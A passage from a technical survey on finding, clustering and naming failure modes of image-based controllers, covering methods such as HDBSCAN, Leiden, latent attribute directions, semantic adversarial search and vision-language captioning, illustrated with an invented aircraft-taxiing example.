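*K-means* places K centres at random, assigns each failure to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It works well when the groups are compact and similar in size. The engineer has to choose K, and the method puts every failure in a group, even an outlier.

A Gaussian mixture can also fit stretched groups and groups of different sizes, and it can generate new members of a group. However, each component's full covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 55 for 10-dimensional codes but 131,328 for 512-dimensional embeddings, far too many to estimate from 400 failures. For embeddings that large, the engineer has to reduce the dimension first or restrict each component to one variance per coordinate.

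Density-based algorithms find crowded areas of any shape and label isolated points as noise. DBSCAN counts the neighbours of each failure within a distance ε. Failures with enough neighbours become core points, and core points within ε of each other join the same group, along with any other failures within ε of them. A single value of ε works badly when one group is tight and another is loose. HDBSCAN addresses this by trying all values. At a large ε, all the failures form one group, which splits and loses members as ε shrinks. HDBSCAN keeps the groups that persist over the longest range of ε.

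HDBSCAN has two main settings. The *minimum cluster size* is the smallest number of failures that counts as a group. A value of 15 would keep the 60 invented failures with a hidden centreline but discard a group of 12. The *minimum samples* setting controls how many near neighbours a failure needs before its surroundings count as dense, and raising it labels more failures as noise.

Community detection starts from a graph in which each failure is linked to its k most similar failures, and looks for sets with many links inside and few links out. A common way to score a division is its modularity:

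Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [ Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m ], summed over pairs in the same group

Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between failures i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of i's links, and m is the total weight of all links. The second term is the weight expected between i and j by chance. The method needs only a list of similar pairs, so it works for data with no useful coordinates, such as sequences of events.

| Algorithm | What the engineer sets | Odd failures | Suits |
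| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | Number of groups | Forced into a group | Compact groups of similar size |
| Gaussian mixture with Dirichlet process | Upper limit on groups, weight cut-off | Forced into a group | Few dimensions, or when new examples are needed |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size, minimum samples | Labelled as noise | Irregular shapes and uneven densities |
| Community detection | Number of neighbours, similarity measure | Usually forced into a group | Sequences and other data without coordinates |

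### Clustering driving failures by their events

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) use community detection in *Dynasto*, a method for testing driving controllers in closed loop. In the simulation, the controlled car shares a two-lane highway with one other vehicle, which tries to cause a collision. The controllers receive positions and speeds, and the setup has no camera or image generator.

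Before clustering, they discard collisions that were the other vehicle's fault, for example because it cut in too close for the controlled car to react. They also remove near-duplicates by comparing the last eight steps before each collision. Both steps are worth copying. Without the second, a density-based algorithm could group near-duplicates into a false failure mode.

Humeniuk and colleagues then turn each collision into a sequence of event codes, one per time step. For example, 6 means that the other vehicle cuts in ahead, 7 that it slows down in the same lane, 0 that nothing notable happens, and 999 that the vehicles collide. The distance d between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and the link between the two failures has weight 1/(1 + d). The Leiden algorithm then searches for the grouping with the highest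 modularity. For each of two controllers, it sorted about 200 distinct failures into about 12 groups.

The groups included rear-end collisions in which the controlled car failed to brake and side collisions in which it changed lanes without enough room. In one group, which appeared for only one of the controllers, the car moved to avoid the other vehicle, then turned back into it.

Event sequences make it easier to compare failures in which the same event happens at different steps, but long pauses still add to the distance because each time step is recorded separately. If a vehicle cuts in and brakes two steps later in one failure and ten steps later in another, the second sequence has eight more zeros. The distance between them is therefore at least 8, even though the same events happen in the same order. Merging repeated events before the comparison would remove this difference, but it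 would also remove any information about how long things lasted.

Humeniuk and colleagues chose Leiden because it assigns every failure to a group and has few settings. They picked the number of neighbours using about 100 scenarios that they had already sorted into seven groups. An engineer who has never seen the failures would need to sort a sample by hand first. The engineer would also have to name the events in advance and detect them automatically. Detection is easy with positions and speeds but much harder with images, where detecting "the centreline disappears" is itself a vision problem.

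### A comparison of 99 pipelines

Most studies try one combination of features and clustering algorithm. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2024), Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues compared 99 combinations on six networks. The networks detect gaze direction, drowsiness, head pose, other cars and unattended children, or predict a steering angle. They were tested on single images, not in a closed loop.

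To know which failures belonged together, the researchers created some with known causes. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them, for example by darkening or blurring them or drawing a mask over a face, until the network failed. They mixed these with ordinary failures and checked whether each pipeline grouped images with the same cause.

A pipeline has three parts:

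- **Features.** Four networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception), each with and without fine-tuning on the task's own images; an autoencoder; and two kinds of heatmap that show which pixels or neurons drove the failing network's output.
- **Dimension reduction.** None, principal component analysis, or UMAP.
- **Clustering.** K-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN.

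That makes 11 × 3 × 3 = 99 pipelines. Attaoui and colleagues measured *purity*, the share of a cluster's images that have its most common cause, and *coverage*, the share of causes for which at least one cluster is 90% pure. They also varied how often each cause occurred and called a cause rare if it accounted for less than 18% of the failures.

| Pipeline (no fine-tuning) | Average purity | Causes covered, of 29 | Coverage of rare causes | Clusters per covered cause |
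| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 85% | 6.2 |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 71% | 6.6 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 82% | 5.6 |
| ResNet-50, no reduction, HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 24 | 66% | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, k-means | 91.0% | 20 | 46% | 1.2 |

ResNet-50 with UMAP and DBSCAN gave the purest clusters, but Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN because it handled rare causes best. It also found every cause, with 87% purity, when they tested it on ordinary failures that they had not created, in the three networks where they could work out likely causes from the simulator's settings. A pipeline that used the failing network's heatmaps was purer (92%) but missed some causes. The heatmaps had done worse in the main test, probably because darkness, blur and noise affect every pixel, while a heatmap shows which parts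 of the image mattered.

The last column matters most for a short list of failure modes. The recommended pipeline produced 174 clusters for 28 causes. Neither measure penalises this, because a cluster of one image is always 100% pure and extra clusters cannot lower the coverage. K-means produced 24 clusters but missed nine of the 29 causes. Attaoui and colleagues consider the redundant clusters a minor drawback, since their earlier user study found that five images per cluster are enough to recognise a cause. That is reasonable for an engineer looking for every hazard, but the engineer still has to merge the clusters before counting or ranking failure modes.

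### When groups reflect the scene

Fine-tuning the feature network on the task's own images made the clusters much worse. Median purity was 80% for the pre-trained networks without fine-tuning, but with fine-tuning it fell to 40% for the density-based algorithms and 27% for k-means. Attaoui and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned networks had learned to describe ordinary images of the task, so they grouped the failures by what those images normally show, such as which class a face was close to, rather than by the darkness or blur that had caused the failure.

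The same thing can happen with any features if an algorithm is given only the failures. On the invented runway, the view changes most with distance along the runway, so a clustering algorithm might split the 400 failures into 220 on the first half and 180 on the second. But if 5,500 of the 10,000 rollouts were on the first half and 4,500 on the second, the failure rate is 4% on both, so the groups reflect a real difference in the view but not in how often failures occur. If 1,000 of the rollouts were in the dark, however, the 200 dark failures give a failure rate of 20%, five times the average.

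The simplest correction is to cluster successes and failures together and then compute each group's failure rate. If there are too many successes to include, the engineer can take a random sample and scale the counts back up. For example, if the engineer clusters the 400 failures with 400 of the 9,600 successes, each sampled success stands for 24. A group with 200 failures and 33 sampled successes then has a failure rate of 200 / (200 + 24 × 33) ≈ 20%, even though 86% of its sampled members are failures. The sample must be random, because taking the nearest successful code to each failure would give a misleading rate.

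Clustering first and checking the rates afterwards can still miss a failure mode if the clusters cut across it. An *error-aware mixture* uses the outcomes while it forms the groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted one in *Domino* (2022), a method for finding groups of images on which a classifier errs more often than usual. For a classifier, the mixture has one factor for the true label and one for the predicted label. A rollout only succeeds or fails, so one factor is enough, and the fit maximises

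ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ · N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ) · [ rⱼ^yᵢ (1 − rⱼ)^(1−yᵢ) ]^γ

zᵢ is the embedding of rollout i, yᵢ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded, and rⱼ is the failure rate of group j. The Gaussian term favors groups whose members have similar embeddings, and the bracketed term favors groups whose members have the same outcome. The weight γ sets the balance between the two terms.

For example, suppose a rollout lies midway between two groups of equal weight and spread, one with a failure rate of 50% and the other with 4%. At γ = 1, the rollout belongs to the first group with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.04) = 93% if it failed and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.96) = 34% if it succeeded. At γ = 0, the outcome has no effect and the method is an ordinary Gaussian mixture. At γ = 10, a successful rollout would belong to the first group with probability about 0.15%.

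In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, the Gaussian term can differ between groups by a factor of e¹⁰ or more, so γ usually has to be well above 1 for outcomes to affect the grouping. But if γ is too large, the mixture separates failures from successes regardless of what they look like. The engineer can try several values and discard any group whose failure rate is close to the overall 4%.

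### Common mistakes in the groups

Making too many groups is safer than making too few, so it makes sense to start with many small groups and merge them. Two groups with the same cause look alike, and a person can merge them after a glance at each. A group that mixes two causes is harder to spot. If one image in ten has a different cause, a random sample of five images will include none of those images 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

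Scenes that run from dusk to full night may form one long, thin region, and k-means tends to cut such regions into pieces. The engineer can check whether two groups belong together by testing whether the codes between them also fail.

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) suggests why this might work. The study looked for starting noise that makes a text-to-image diffusion model produce a bad picture, and found that some noise led to distorted images whatever the prompt. These codes formed connected regions in which any sample gave a similar distortion, and statistical tests did not mark them as unusual draws from the prior. A region can be connected even where the distances between codes carry little information. An engineer can look for a connection between two codes by moving from one to the other and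 checking whether the codes in between also fail.

A curved path avoids the atypically short codes that lie on the straight line between the two:

z(t) = cos(πt/2) z₁ + sin(πt/2) z₂, for t from 0 to 1

The engineer picks one code from each group, both of which fail from the same starting state, decodes nine codes along the arc between them, and runs a rollout from that state for each. Two independent codes are nearly perpendicular, so every code on the arc has about the typical length. Twenty pairs take 180 rollouts. If almost all of the rollouts fail and the images change gradually in one respect, the two groups are probably one mode. If many succeed, the groups may still be connected by another path, so this is weaker evidence that they are separate.

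Liu and colleagues found failures in the generator, with no controller involved. A generator of taxiing images could also have regions where its images are distorted, and any controller might fail there. These failures would form a tight cluster that could be mistaken for a weakness of the controller, so the engineer should look at the decoded images before reporting it as one.

A failure can have two causes, such as darkness and a vehicle hiding the centreline. K-means, HDBSCAN and Leiden each assign such a failure to at most one group. A mixture model gives it a probability for each group, but a 50–50 split means that the failure is equally likely to belong to either group, not that both causes are present. If there are enough of these failures, they may form their own group, which then looks like a new failure mode. The engineer should allow a failure to carry two labels and count it under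 both, so the modes' shares may add up to more than 100%.

In the comparison by Attaoui and colleagues, no pipeline worked well for causes that made up less than 5% of the failures. A density-based algorithm tends to label these failures as noise, and k-means spreads them over other groups. Community detection can lose them too. Suppose a graph of the 400 failures has about 3,000 links, and two separate groups of 12 failures are each fully linked internally. Once four links join the two groups, merging them raises modularity.

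In the worked example, 5% is 20 failures, exactly the number in the unassigned group. They could be 20 unrelated accidents or several small modes. Clustering only these 20 again, with a lower minimum cluster size, may reveal a pattern. The engineer can also draw 50 new codes close to each of the 20 and run them, 1,000 rollouts in all. If 30 of the 50 codes around one of these failures also fail, that failure belongs to a region that the first search barely sampled, and the new failures give the clustering algorithm enough members to form a group.

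## Linking failures to attributes such as time of day or occlusion

To describe a group of failure codes, the engineer needs a way to measure an attribute, such as darkness, for any code. It also helps to change that attribute while keeping the rest of the scene the same. In many generators, a single direction in latent space allows both.

### Directions from labelled codes

The engineer draws codes from the prior, decodes them, and has a person or an image classifier label each image as dark or light. A linear classifier fitted to the labelled codes gives a flat boundary wᵀz + b = 0, with most dark scenes on one side. The attribute direction is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, n = w/‖w‖, and the edit is

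z′ = z + αn

A code's darkness score is its signed distance from the boundary, nᵀz + b/‖w‖, and the edit raises that score by α. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) edited faces this way in *InterFaceGAN*, using labels from classifiers trained on annotated photographs.

Under a standard Gaussian prior, the score has a standard deviation of 1, so an edit with α = 3 changes the score a lot, but in 512 dimensions it lengthens a typical code only from 22.6 to about 22.8. An edit with α = 20 lengthens the code to about 30, far from any code used in training, and the image may be badly distorted.

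The engineer can label an attribute in all 10,000 rollouts, not only the failures, which helps because estimating a direction in many dimensions takes a lot of data. Suppose half the scenes are dark, and the engineer estimates n by subtracting the average light code from the average dark code. With 512 coordinates, the estimate is about 55° from the true direction with 400 labelled codes and about 16° with 10,000. A flat boundary can also separate almost any 400 codes in 512 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random, so the engineer should test it on codes left out of the fit.

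### Directions without labels

If nobody has listed the attributes, the engineer can start with the directions that change the image most and see what they do. To find such directions, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) applied principal component analysis to a generator's intermediate codes or features in *GANSpace*. The same analysis would not single out any direction in the input codes, because a standard Gaussian varies equally in every direction.

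*SeFa* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) uses the generator's weights and needs no samples. If the first layer computes y = Az + b, then an edit changes its output by

A(z + αn) + b − y = αAn

The unit vectors n that maximize ‖An‖ are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. AᵀA is the pull-back metric from earlier, computed for the first layer alone. Both methods rank directions by how much they change the scene, so on the invented runway the top directions would probably be distance along the runway and overall brightness. A faded dash would rank far lower, even if the controller is sensitive to it.

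In style-based generators, single style channels are a third source of directions. The edit adds α to one style value and leaves the others unchanged. A StyleGAN2 that makes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels has 9,088 such channels, compared with 512 input numbers. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) matched channels to known attributes by comparing each channel's values between images with different labels.

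Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee that unlabelled directions match the attributes a person would name. For any prior with two or more independent coordinates, there are infinitely many ways to remap the codes so that their distribution stays the same but every new coordinate depends on every old one.

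A rotation gives a simple example. Suppose z₁ controls darkness, z₂ controls how worn the paint is, and both are independent standard Gaussians. Then

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator that takes u₁ and u₂ can produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies, but each of its inputs changes both darkness and wear. No collection of unlabelled images could show which generator is the "right" one.

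Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and settings affected the result more than the choice of method. Under the theorem, a particular architecture may still separate useful attributes, as style channels often seem to, but the engineer needs labels to check this. With enough labels, fitting a boundary would recover the darkness direction in the rotated generator too.

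### Attributes that change together

Night scenes tend to have vehicles with headlights on. If the generator learned from such images, the darkness direction n₁ will also add headlights, and the engineer can't tell whether the aircraft failed because the centreline was dim or because of glare. Suppose n₂ is the headlight direction, fitted in the same way. Subtracting the part of n₁ that points along n₂ gives

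n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂

which leaves the headlight score unchanged. As an invented example, let n₁ᵀn₂ = 0.6. An edit of α = 2 along n₁ raises the darkness score by 2 and the headlight score by 1.2. The projected direction has length 0.8, so after rescaling it to length 1 the engineer needs α = 2.5 to raise darkness by 2, and the headlight score doesn't move.

To hold several attributes fixed, the engineer can put their directions in the columns of a matrix N and use n₁ − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀn₁, which removes the part of n₁ that lies along any of them. Subtracting the projections one at a time leaves some of that part behind unless the attributes' directions are perpendicular.

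The projection works badly when two attributes almost always occur together. For standard Gaussian codes, n₁ᵀn₂ equals the correlation between the two scores. At 0.99, the projected direction keeps only 14% of its length, and darkening the scene by 2 would take a step of about 14, which leads to codes unlike those used in training. If every night image in the training data had headlights, no projection can make up for the missing examples of dark scenes without them. The scores are also only linear approximations, so the engineer should check the decoded images to confirm that the headlights did not change.

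### Time of day and occlusion

A single direction suits an attribute that runs from less to more, but the hour of the day is a cycle. An edit from 22:00 to 02:00 along an "hour" direction would pass back through the afternoon and the morning. The engineer can replace the hour h with two numbers,

c = cos(2πh/24) and s = sin(2πh/24)

and fit a direction to each. At 22:00 the pair is (0.87, −0.5) and at 02:00 it is (0.87, 0.5), so the edit changes only s. Using brightness instead of the hour would merge dawn and dusk, when the sun is on opposite sides of the aircraft and shadows fall in opposite directions.

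In these two coordinates, a flat boundary cuts the day into two intervals, one of which can run across midnight. One such boundary can't mark off two separate bad periods. The taxiing system that Fremont and colleagues tested did badly in the early morning and again at 2 or 3 p.m. in clear weather, so describing its failures would take two rules.

Occlusion is a local attribute. A vehicle can hide the centreline at twenty metres or at sixty, on the left or on the right, and these scenes need not lie in one direction from the unobstructed ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, give a way to find local edits in a face generator, using a mask that marks one part of the image. Let J₀ be the Jacobian for the pixels inside the mask and J₁ the Jacobian for those outside. The method has two steps:

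1. Collect the eigenvectors of J₁ᵀJ₁ whose eigenvalues are near zero, as the columns of a matrix W. Moving along them hardly changes anything outside the mask.
2. Find the eigenvector a of WᵀJ₀ᵀJ₀W with the largest eigenvalue. The direction n = Wa then changes the masked region as much as possible.

When Li and colleagues used only the pixels inside a mask around the mouth, the edit also changed the colour of the face. Restricting the edit with W kept the change to the mouth. However, edits to the outline of the face became weaker with each restriction they added.

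On the runway, the mask would cover the centreline ahead of the aircraft. But a Jacobian describes the generator only near one code, so a direction that hides the centreline in one scene may do nothing in another. Measuring occlusion in the image is often easier. The simulation records the aircraft's position, so the engineer can calculate where the centreline should appear. A segmentation model, which labels each pixel by object type, can then estimate the share of the line that a vehicle covers. Checking only for missing paint would count dark scenes as occluded.

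### Directions that separate failures from successes

The engineer can also start from the outcomes, by fitting a boundary between failures and successes and then finding what changes across it. To fit the boundary, Jain and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM) for each class, using images held back from the original training. An SVM is a linear classifier that places the boundary as far as it can from the examples on either side. The normal vector of the boundary is the failure direction. The SVM's accuracy on held-out images measures how consistent the failures are. When Jain and colleagues planted biases of different strengths in the face data, this accuracy closely followed the strength of the bias.

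They described the direction with captions. If r is the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", and c is the embedding of a more specific one, then

ĉ = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

represents what the extra words add. They then picked the captions whose ĉ lay furthest towards the failing side.

On the face data, the two rare groups made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the SVM flagged as errors. In another test, on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, most of the training images were removed from one of the five subclasses in each class. In 80% of the classes, the caption for the depleted subclass ranked as the hardest, compared with 20% by chance.

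It can be unclear which attribute such a direction reflects. In a test on chest X-rays, a classifier had to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid. Among images without effusion, 38% were taken from front to back, a position that hospitals use for patients who can't stand. These images made up 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the images that the SVM flagged. The classifier may rely on the position, as Jain and colleagues suggest. But the flagged images were also blurrier and darker, and these patients were probably sicker, so the direction could reflect any of these differences.

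Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only the most prominent failure mode in each class. In the invented runway example, a single boundary separating all 400 failures from the successes would have a normal vector that mixes darkness, painted markings and hidden centrelines. The engineer can instead fit a separate boundary between each cluster of failures and the successes, which gives one direction per cluster.

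Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, worked with style channels. They blurred half of the MNIST digits and added noise to them, then trained a StyleGAN2 on the whole set. For a digit classifier with 97% test accuracy, they scored each channel j by

scoreⱼ = average over s of ∂C_y(G(s)) / ∂sⱼ

where G makes an image from the style vector s, and C_y is the classifier's output for the true digit y. The score's size shows how strongly the channel affects the classifier, and its sign shows which way to move to make the output worse.

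Le Coz and colleagues looked at the ten highest-ranked channels. Three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it, and one made it fainter. On the top channels, the values for misclassified images clearly differed from those for correctly classified ones, but on random channels they did not. They then started from the average image of each digit and changed one channel until the classifier's probability for that digit fell to 0.50.

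For the digit 3, several of these edits produced something like an 8, a 1 or a 5, so a classifier that stops labelling the image a 3 is correct. The equivalent mistake in closed-loop driving is an edit that moves the centreline in the image, because the right steering angle changes with it. Averaging can also hide a channel's effect, since the score is close to zero if raising the channel hurts the output for half of the images and helps it for the other half. Le Coz and colleagues tested only generated images.

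A generator may also leave out the detail that matters, as one of the early taxiing generators did with the centreline dashes. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with StylEx, which trains a StyleGAN2 together with the classifier under study. An encoder turns a real image into a code, and the generator rebuilds the image from the code and the classifier's output. The training loss penalises the generator if the classifier responds differently to the original and the rebuilt image.

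A search called AttFind then picks the style channels. It starts from images that the classifier does not assign to a chosen class, raises and lowers every channel in each image, and keeps the channel that increases the class's score most on average. It sets aside the images that this channel explains and repeats the search on the rest. The table shows the share of 1,000 images whose classification changed after edits to at most ten channels.

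| Classifier | Standard GAN, channels chosen by label differences | Standard GAN, AttFind | GAN trained with the classifier, AttFind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Training with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas, where the standard GAN produced only healthy eyes. The drawback is that the engineer must retrain the generator for each new controller.

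### Searching for edits that cause failures

Three other methods search for changes to the scene that make a network fail, while trying to keep the correct answer the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, learn one edit Δs that they add to the style vectors of many images, by minimising

L = L_target + 10 · L_CLIP + 100 · L_SSIM + ‖Δs‖₁

L_target pushes the network towards a wrong output. L_CLIP keeps CLIP's classification of the image the same; without it, an edit meant to fool a gender classifier changed the person's gender. L_SSIM preserves the image's structure, and the last term keeps the edit small. The method learns several edits at once and, for each image, updates only the one that affects the network most, so that different edits specialise in different weaknesses.

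One way to name an edit is to embed each image in CLIP before and after the edit, then compare the difference with the change in a caption's embedding when an attribute is added. The candidate attributes come from a language model. The attribute whose caption difference best matches the image difference ranks first.

They tested this on three face classifiers with planted biases. One learned gender from 10,000 smiling men and 10,000 unsmiling women, with only 100 unsmiling men and 100 smiling women. "Smiling" ranked first for this classifier, and "lipstick" ranked first for one that detected glasses. For an age classifier biased towards bangs, "bangs" ranked second to "brown hair". In the dataset, 85.8% of the people with brown hair were labelled "young", so the edit had probably found a real bias that nobody had planted. The method also worked with a diffusion model in place of the GAN.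 On a road segmentation network, the top attributes were "dirt road", "potholes/roadworks" and "snow-covered road", but there was no planted bias to check them against.

MIRAGE applies a similar idea to driving scenes. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, attack MapTR, a network that draws a map of lane dividers and road boundaries from six car cameras. Their search has four steps:

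1. Encode the real camera images as latent codes z₀.
2. Add a small change δ, then noise, and run only the last 6 of the diffusion model's 20 denoising steps, so that the scene stays close to the original.
3. Feed the true road layout to the generator throughout, so that the lanes stay where they were.
4. Adjust δ over 30 rounds to make MapTR miss boundaries or invent them.

A text constraint steers the search by rewarding changes in the CLIP embedding that point towards a prompt such as "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface", and penalising changes towards "distorted cars, warped buildings, unnatural sky".

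Over 100 scenes, the search cut the number of boundaries MapTR detected from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene, a drop of 57.7%. The drop was the same with the shadow prompt and 53.8% with the wet-road prompt. Wang, Song and colleagues conclude that the constraint does little to reduce the search's effectiveness, which is useful for finding realistic failures. But the results also weaken any claim that shadows cause the failures, since the search did equally well without the shadow prompt. When the aim was to make MapTR detect boundaries that weren't there, the prompts helped slightly, raising the increase from 20.9% to 23.4% for shadows and 23.9% for a wet road.

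In 52% of the scenes, a path planned from the faulty map crossed a boundary that MapTR had detected in the original images. The test was not closed-loop, because no simulated car drove along these paths. It used one generator and one mapping network. The team also chalked rough copies of two patterns on a private road and filmed them from a car. With one pattern, MapTR again missed a lane divider, and with the other it drew a pedestrian crossing that did not exist. They present the road test only as a proof of concept.

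*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, and does not use latent directions. An expert arranges the features that should not matter in a tree, where "vehicle in front" might branch into "type" and "colour", and "colour" into "green" and "blue". An image-editing model changes one feature according to a prompt. The edits that make the network break the requirement go to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It lists what changed in each failing edit, and a clustering algorithm merges phrases such as "blue" and "dark blue". The next round tests the most common changes separately.

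For a network that controls steering and acceleration, this process found that changing the front vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal led to failures, although teal was not in the expert's tree. Blue described 69% of the failing pairs in one round. Without the share of blue vehicles among the harmless edits, this figure doesn't show that blue is a problem. The next round, which changes only the colour to blue and records how often the network fails, is the better evidence. Testing a general attribute can miss failures caused by a more specific one. For a network that detects large rocks on Mars, prompts to change the weather in general caused no failures, but prompts for a dust storm did.

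### From scores to a readable rule

An engineer needs a statement such as "dark, and more than three metres from the centreline", rather than numerical directions and scores. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) produce such statements with SEDE, a method for networks that monitor the inside of a car. A genetic algorithm adjusts a simulator until its images resemble a group of real failing images. A rule-learning algorithm then finds the ranges of simulator parameters that the simulated images share. The expressions are readable because the parameters already have names.

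A latent code has no named parameters, but attribute scores can take their place. The engineer records each rollout's scores and starting state, then has a rule learner or a small decision tree look for conditions that raise the failure rate. For the invented aircraft, the result might look like this:

| Rule (invented) | Matching rollouts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
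| Dark | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 50% |
| Dark, start more than 3 m from the centreline | 400 | 180 | 45% | 45% |
| Dark, start within 3 m of the centreline | 600 | 20 | 3% | 5% |
| Centreline more than half hidden at some step | 900 | 68 | 8% | 17% |
| Centreline more than half hidden for 8 steps in a row | 150 | 60 | 40% | 15% |

Darkness is harmless when the aircraft starts near the centreline, where the failure rate is slightly below the overall 4%. A direction fitted only to the latent codes would not capture this, because the codes don't include the starting state.

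The last two rows differ only in how long the condition lasts. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe failures with signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that unfold over time. They search for expressions that lead to likely failures of a simulated car, in a left turn across traffic and at a pedestrian crossing. If h(t) is the hidden share of the centreline at step t, the last rule in the table is

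F G[0,7] ( h > 0.5 )

F means "at some step", and G[0,7] means "at that step and the seven after it". The expression also has a numerical value, which is positive when the rule holds and shows by how much:

ρ = max over t of [ min over k = 0…7 of ( h(t + k) − 0.5 ) ]

If the rule requires only three steps in a row, a rollout with h = 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 gives ρ = 0.1, because the highest minimum over any three consecutive steps is 0.6. The value is the same whether the vehicle appears at step 20 or step 60, so the rule groups failures that a step-by-step comparison of codes would separate.

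A learner that tries many attributes and thresholds will find some rules that fit by chance. If the engineer tests 200 irrelevant attributes at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will appear to matter. The engineer should learn the rules on half of the rollouts and compute the failure rates on the other half. If a rule also holds on the second half, the attribute and the failures occur together. To find out whether the attribute causes the failures, the engineer has to change the attribute and rerun the loop.

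## Naming failure modes with captions and vision-language models

A rule such as "dark, and more than three metres from the centreline" can only use attributes that someone thought to label. Captioning models, which write a sentence about an image, and vision-language models (VLMs) can suggest names that go beyond those labels.

The engineer can group the failures by their images and then name each group. This takes few model calls because the model is shown only a few images per group, but images that lie close together in an embedding may not share anything a person can describe. Alternatively, the engineer can have a model explain every failure and then group the explanations. These groups are easier to name, but the failures can't be grouped by a cause the model overlooks. For 400 failures the extra model calls cost little, so the choice depends mostly on which method's mistakes are easier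 to catch.

### Naming a finished group

*Domino*, the source of the error-aware mixture described earlier, also names the groups it finds. It averages the CLIP embeddings of a group's images, subtracts the average for the whole class, and searches a large collection of phrases for the one whose embedding t gives the highest score:

score(t) = t · (m_group − m_class)

A rollout has no class, but the average of the successful rollouts can serve instead. A phrase's score for a group is its similarity to the group's average image minus its similarity to the average success. Suppose "an airport runway" has a similarity of 0.30 to both the average image of group B and the average success, while "a painted stripe beside the centreline" has similarities of 0.24 and 0.19. The stripe phrase then scores 0.05 and the runway phrase 0. Without the subtraction, the runway phrase would score highest for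 every group.

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, tested a version of this subtraction against other ways to describe how two sets of images differ. They built 187 pairs of sets with known differences. Some pairs differ in style, weather or time of day, while the hardest differ subtly, such as a set of people practising yoga in the mountains and a set of people meditating there.

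Their own method, VisDiff, has two stages. In the first, a captioning model describes 20 random images from each set, and a language model reads the 40 captions and proposes differences between the sets. Repeating this with new samples gives a longer list of candidates. In the second, CLIP scores every image in both sets against each candidate, and VisDiff ranks the candidates by AUROC, the probability that a random image from one set scores higher than a random image from the other. A candidate that doesn't separate the sets at all gets 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly gets 1. In the invented runway example, "painted markings beside the centreline" might get 0.85 and "overcast sky" 0.52.

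| How the candidates arise (CLIP ranks them in every row) | Style, weather, time of day: top guess / best of five | Subtle differences: top guess / best of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract average embeddings, then turn the result into text | 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.12 / 0.23 |
| Show LLaVA-1.5 all 40 images in one grid | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.28 / 0.43 |
| Show GPT-4V all 40 images in one grid | 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.74 |
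| Caption each image, then compare the captions with GPT-4 | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.61 / 0.80 |

GPT-4 graded the answers, with half marks for partial matches. Its grades had a correlation of 0.80 with the average of four human annotators.

Subtraction works when one set has a property that the other lacks. As Dunlap and colleagues point out, "clipart of an image" minus "an image" leaves "clipart", but "cat" minus "dog" leaves nothing meaningful. The engineer can subtract the average success from group A to get "dark", but can't expect a name from subtracting group C from group B. The caption-based method is safer for subtler differences, such as a worn centreline.

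These image sets were cleaner than most clusters of failures, since Dunlap and colleagues collected each one to show a single property. If a group mixes two causes, 20 captions will probably mention both, and the language model may produce a vague description that covers them. When no candidate scores much above 0.5, the engineer should consider splitting the group before trying another prompt.

### Descriptions that exclude near misses

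A description can fit every failure in a group and also fit hundreds of successes. One remedy is to show the vision-language model both the failures and successes that closely resemble them, so that it has to describe how they differ.

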